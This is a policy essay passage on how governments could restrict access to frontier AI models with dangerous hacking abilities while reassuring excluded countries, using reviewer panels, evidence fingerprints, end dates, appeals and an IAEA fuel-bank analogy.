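For an AI model, the reviewers might come from the United States, Britain, Singapore, Brazil and Kenya. They would use the model on the developer's servers, repeat the government's tests and add their own, without receiving the weights. Including reviewers from non-aligned states matters because an endorsement is weak evidence if the reviewer would have given it anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American reviewer would confirm a real danger 95 per cent of the time and a false one 80 per cent of the time, while a Brazilian reviewer would confirm them 90 and 15 per cent of the time. The American may be the better scientist, but an official in Accra has no way to know that. If the official starts with even odds, she becomes 54 per cent confident of the danger when only the American has reported and confirms it, and 86 per cent confident when only the Brazilian has.

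The reviewers could publish a good deal without helping an attacker:

- which version of the model they tested, and when
- whether it crossed the published threshold
- how often the best open-weight model did the same
- whether a milder measure, such as vetting users, would work about as well
- how many reviewers agreed

AISI already publishes success rates, times and costs for its test networks. Biology would require more caution, because even naming the step a model helps with might tell someone where to look. The reviewers might therefore report only how much better people did on biology tasks with the model than with the internet alone.

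On the day it acts, the restricting government can also publish a digital fingerprint of its evidence, a short string of characters that a program computes from the file. Changing a single letter of the file would produce a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. Once defenders have repaired the flaws, the government releases the file, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint. A match proves that officials did not write the evidence afterwards, but not that the evidence was any good. A government could also refuse to release the file.

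Confidential review has its own risks. A reviewer might pass what she learns to her country's spies. Washington would raise this objection first. Her government might also depend on American aid or Chinese loans and press her to vote as its donor or lender wants. Publishing only the vote totals would give her some protection, but if the reviewers disagreed, it would also hide how the reviewers outsiders cared most about had voted.

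### End dates that mean something

An end date can reassure those excluded that a temporary restriction won't become permanent, but only if renewing the restriction is difficult. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

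Renewal should therefore require fresh evidence. For a restriction based on a model's hacking ability, the obvious evidence is a new comparison with the best open-weight models. AISI estimates that these lag by four to seven months, which suggests that a restriction should last about six months before it needs renewal. The reviewers, rather than the officials who imposed the restriction, should decide whether the gap remains. A government could still let one restriction expire and immediately announce an almost identical one, so the rule has to cover any restriction based on the same ability.

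### Reasons and appeals

Written reasons and appeals help a customer who accepts that the danger is real but thinks the government has wrongly excluded it. The United Nations has some experience with appeals that involve secret evidence. In 2001 it put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets without giving him reasons or a hearing. The European Court of Justice annulled the European measure against him in 2008. The next year, the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson to examine requests to leave the list, and governments can show the ombudsperson secret evidence in confidence.

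Since 2011, a name comes off the list when the ombudsperson recommends it, unless all 15 members of the Council's sanctions committee agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. This puts the burden on those who want the restriction to continue. A similar rule for AI would restore the hospital's access unless the government persuaded somebody outside its own export office to keep the restriction. But Kadi stayed on the list for eleven years, until 2012. A hospital needs an answer within weeks, and some access in the meantime.

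### Help for foreign defenders

Excluded countries also fear that a restriction will leave their networks vulnerable while the restricting state repairs its own or looks for ways into theirs. Woodward and Rogoyski want developers to keep serving national cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders in allied states even when they cut off the public. Ferren points out that the United States also benefits from such access, because its military bases in places like Japan depend on local power, water and communications. He expects developers to find it harder to subsidise defenders once the developers have shareholders to satisfy, and he wants the American government to provide money.

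Both arguments are about allies. The case for giving Ghana access is that criminals often attack one country through hacked computers in another, so an unprotected network in Accra can be used to attack computers in Ohio. Giving access through each country's national cybersecurity agency would also avoid a problem with Project Glasswing, which favoured organisations with very large numbers of users when it selected partners.

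A cautious developer could offer a scanning service instead of releasing the model. Ghana's agency would submit the software its hospitals use and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The service would be hard to misuse for attacks on other countries, but whoever ran it would learn exactly where Ghanaian hospitals were vulnerable. Ghana would have good reason to ask for the service to be run outside the United States and for a rule against sharing the results with intelligence agencies, though it could hardly check that the rule was followed.

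### Why promises of access are weak

A government can promise that foreigners will keep their access and then change its mind. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares American power over models to Iran's position on the Strait of Hormuz. It describes that power as a chokepoint that the United States "can open or close as it sees fit".

Even a formal agreement can fail. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for India's Tarapur power station for thirty years, and India designed the station around that promise. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 gave American officials a serious reason to stop, and Congress later passed a law barring such exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear plants to inspection. India refused and accused the United States of breaking its word. France took over the supply in the early 1980s.

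A contract binds the developer but not its government, and an official order usually excuses the developer from fulfilling the contract. The hospital can still ask for notice, a refund and help moving to another model. It might also negotiate the right to use an older model while it switches, although an order could cover that model too.

Treaties bind governments, but governments can usually leave after giving notice. The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly over one another's territory. The United States left it in November 2020, six months after announcing that it would. Six months' notice would be enough for the Ghanaian hospital to change models. But a treaty on model access would almost certainly contain a security exception, and if the United States could decide for itself when the exception applied, the notice period might do little to protect the hospital.

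A copy of the model in Accra would keep running whatever happened to the contract or the treaty. Developers of closed models resist this because somebody could steal the weights. Gomes lists a partial remedy, the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that keeps data secret even from the machine's owner. Ghana could then run the model without being able to copy it. He also lists chips that check their location to enforce export rules. A chip that can shut down in a forbidden country could also shut down in Accra after a change of policy, so Ghana would want to know who could order the shutdown.

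Governments find it hardest to break promises to countries they depend on. President Macron told the G7 that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could stop at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American developers earn a growing share of their income abroad. They advise states to bargain with any other assets those states control, such as the Dutch company ASML's machines for making advanced chips or Taiwan's chip factories. But the June order showed that security officials may overrule commercial interests, and Ghana has no company comparable to ASML. The 55 states of the African Union could bargain as one large customer, provided that none accepted a better offer for itself.

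### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA owns a reserve of reactor fuel that no single government can withhold. The reserve is meant for cases where a country builds a power station and its supplier then refuses to sell it fuel for political reasons, as happened to India at Tarapur. Fear of such a refusal gives countries a reason to build their own enrichment plants, which could also produce material for bombs.

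In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million for a uranium reserve if governments contributed another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan contributed. The IAEA's board approved the plan in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six countries abstaining, including Brazil, Argentina and South Africa. Some developing countries feared that richer ones would use the reserve as an excuse to stop them from enriching uranium, so the board stated that countries that bought from it would keep the right to do so.

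The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank opened in 2017 at a metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan and received its uranium in late 2019. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. Kazakhstan hosts the material but does not own it, and agreements with Russia and China allow the IAEA to move it across their territory.

A country can buy from the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank if it has lost its supply and can't replace it on the market or from another government. It must have a full inspection agreement with the IAEA, and the agency must have found no sign that the country has diverted nuclear material. The board set these conditions in advance and the director general applies them, so the buyer does not need to win a political vote during a crisis. The buyer pays the market price, which lets the IAEA refill the bank. No country is known to have used the bank, which may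 mean that the market works well or that the bank is too small to matter. A reserve can also reassure people without being used.

The AI equivalent would be a data centre in a country that most others trust, holding a recent model that an international body could run for states whose supplier had cut them off. Clear conditions, international ownership and a host without a frontier developer would all carry over. But uranium keeps for decades, while a model would need replacing every few months, and each replacement would need a producer state's consent. Inspectors also couldn't detect theft by checking for missing material, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place.

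The contents of the bank would also be harder to choose. Low-enriched uranium can run a reactor but can't make a bomb without further enrichment, whereas a model that finds flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. The bank would be most useful for defending networks if it held the newest models, but producer states would be least willing to deposit those.

### The bodies and proposals of 2026

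The "trusted partners" scheme that the G7 discussed in June would have helped its members strengthen their defences against rivals such as China, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, also in The Straits Times, reports that the summit ended with a pledge of closer coordination while leaders were still discussing the scheme. No agreement appears to have followed. Chatham House expects such schemes to increase fears of a security gap between countries with and without access.

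The United States has meanwhile made its own lists. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership of the American trusted-partner programme as highly sought after in corporate America. If American companies find the programme confusing, a foreign hospital is unlikely to work out how to join.

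Woodward and Rogoyski propose access guarantees like those that governments negotiate for energy and defence supplies. A guarantee would include published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies for a breach. Enforceable remedies would improve on a promise, but each country would get the terms it could bargain for, and Ghana would probably get worse ones than Japan.

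In November, four non-aligned states (India, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) joined the United States and five of its partners in signing a declaration on AI supply chains, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The declaration provides for working groups on AI adoption and security, where these four states could ask for guarantees of access, but the commitments Anews describes concern infrastructure and supplies rather than models.

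Gomes proposes an international agency with a role like the IAEA's, supported by chips that can prove what they are running. Every IAEA member has a vote in the general conference, and developing countries hold many of the 35 seats on the board. An AI agency with the same structure would give non-aligned states more power than any other proposal here. It would also need the United States and China to admit inspectors to their data centres. President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard, so this is unlikely to happen soon.

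The network of national AI safety institutes, founded in November 2024, has more modest aims. Its ten founding members included Kenya, Singapore, the United States, Britain and the European Commission, but not China. They have tested models together and compared their methods, which is useful practice for a panel of reviewers. The network can't require anyone to provide a model, and its members have no power to overturn a restriction.

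The UN bodies are open to every state. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States opposed. The panel's members serve as individuals and write reports on the evidence, but they have no right to test unreleased models. Governments held their first UN dialogue on AI in Geneva in July. Chatham House had urged the UN to use the dialogue to build evidence that all sides trust. Such evidence would help a country like Ghana more than another general declaration.

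The United States and China announced their own AI dialogue in September, and the White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At their summit in Shenzhen nine days later, Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called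 for coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

Non-aligned states are not part of this dialogue, but it could still give them useful evidence. If China confirmed an American claim that an American model was dangerous, a state such as Ghana would have reason to believe it, because Chinese officials seldom support American companies in this way. It would be less convincing if the two countries agreed that everyone else should do without powerful models, since both produce them and would gain from the restriction.

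| Body or proposal | State in early December 2026 | What non-aligned states can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| G7 trusted partners | Discussed in June, with no agreed scheme | Nothing |
| Negotiated access guarantees | A proposal | Only their own agreements |
| Agency like the IAEA | A proposal | Leadership, budget and some rules, if it copied the IAEA |
| Network of safety institutes | Active, with joint tests | No binding decisions; Kenya and Singapore take part |
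| UN panel and dialogue | Panel appointed in February; first dialogue in July | The panel's members and mandate, but not access to models |
| US–China dialogue | Agreed in September; more cooperation promised in November | Nothing |

Britain may try to connect some of these efforts. According to LBC, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards and plans to make this the main focus of its G20 presidency. India, Brazil, Indonesia and the African Union belong to the G20, so non-aligned states would have a say. But the group works by consensus, so the United States could block any agreement.

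### A restriction built from these parts

Suppose an American developer finds that its newest model can take over defended hospital networks. The United States has already published a threshold and agreed with four other countries on a panel of five reviewers, from the United States, Britain, Singapore, Brazil and Kenya. The time periods below are suggestions.

1. **Day 0.** The developer's tests put the model over the threshold. The government blocks its hacking functions for every user, at home and abroad, or the whole model if the developer can't separate them. It publishes a short explanation and a fingerprint of the evidence.
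2. **Days 1 to 14.** The reviewers test the model on the developer's servers and compare it with the best open-weight models. If they do not get access, the restriction ends on day 14.
3. **Day 21.** The reviewers publish their findings. The restriction continues only if at least three of them confirm the danger, including one from Singapore, Brazil or Kenya. It then covers only the dangerous functions, for at most six months.
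4. **From day 21.** Vetted defenders in any country can apply for those functions on the same terms. National cybersecurity agencies come first, and all of them get access on the same day. An applicant receives a decision with written reasons within ten days and can appeal to someone outside the government.
5. **Month 5.** The reviewers repeat the comparison with open-weight models.
6. **Month 6.** The restriction ends unless the reviewers find that the model still adds a serious danger. When defenders have repaired the flaws, the government releases its evidence.

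The hospital in Ghana might have to use an older model for three weeks. After that, it could write its letters with the new model, and Ghana's cybersecurity agency could use the restricted functions to look for flaws in the hospital's network. If the United States kept the restriction longer than the reviewers allowed, every other government would know.

This procedure may be too slow for an emergency, which is the strongest objection to it. The June order lasted only eighteen days, so the government would have lifted it before the reviewers published anything. If criminals are already using a model to shut down hospitals, no responsible minister will wait for experts in Singapore and Nairobi to finish their tests. The design therefore lets the government act first and justify itself later. The tests need not take long either. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network took less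 than a day, so reviewers with enough computers could finish ten runs in parallel in a day or two. Arranging security clearances and servers takes longer, but governments can do that in advance.

Letting a government restrict access before review doesn't help if the emergency arises when the restriction is up for renewal. The reviewers might refuse to renew it in month six just as intelligence officers learn of a planned attack from a source they can't reveal, even to the reviewers. A government that sincerely feared the attack would override the refusal, but a government that wanted to keep its advantage could do the same by claiming to have such a source.
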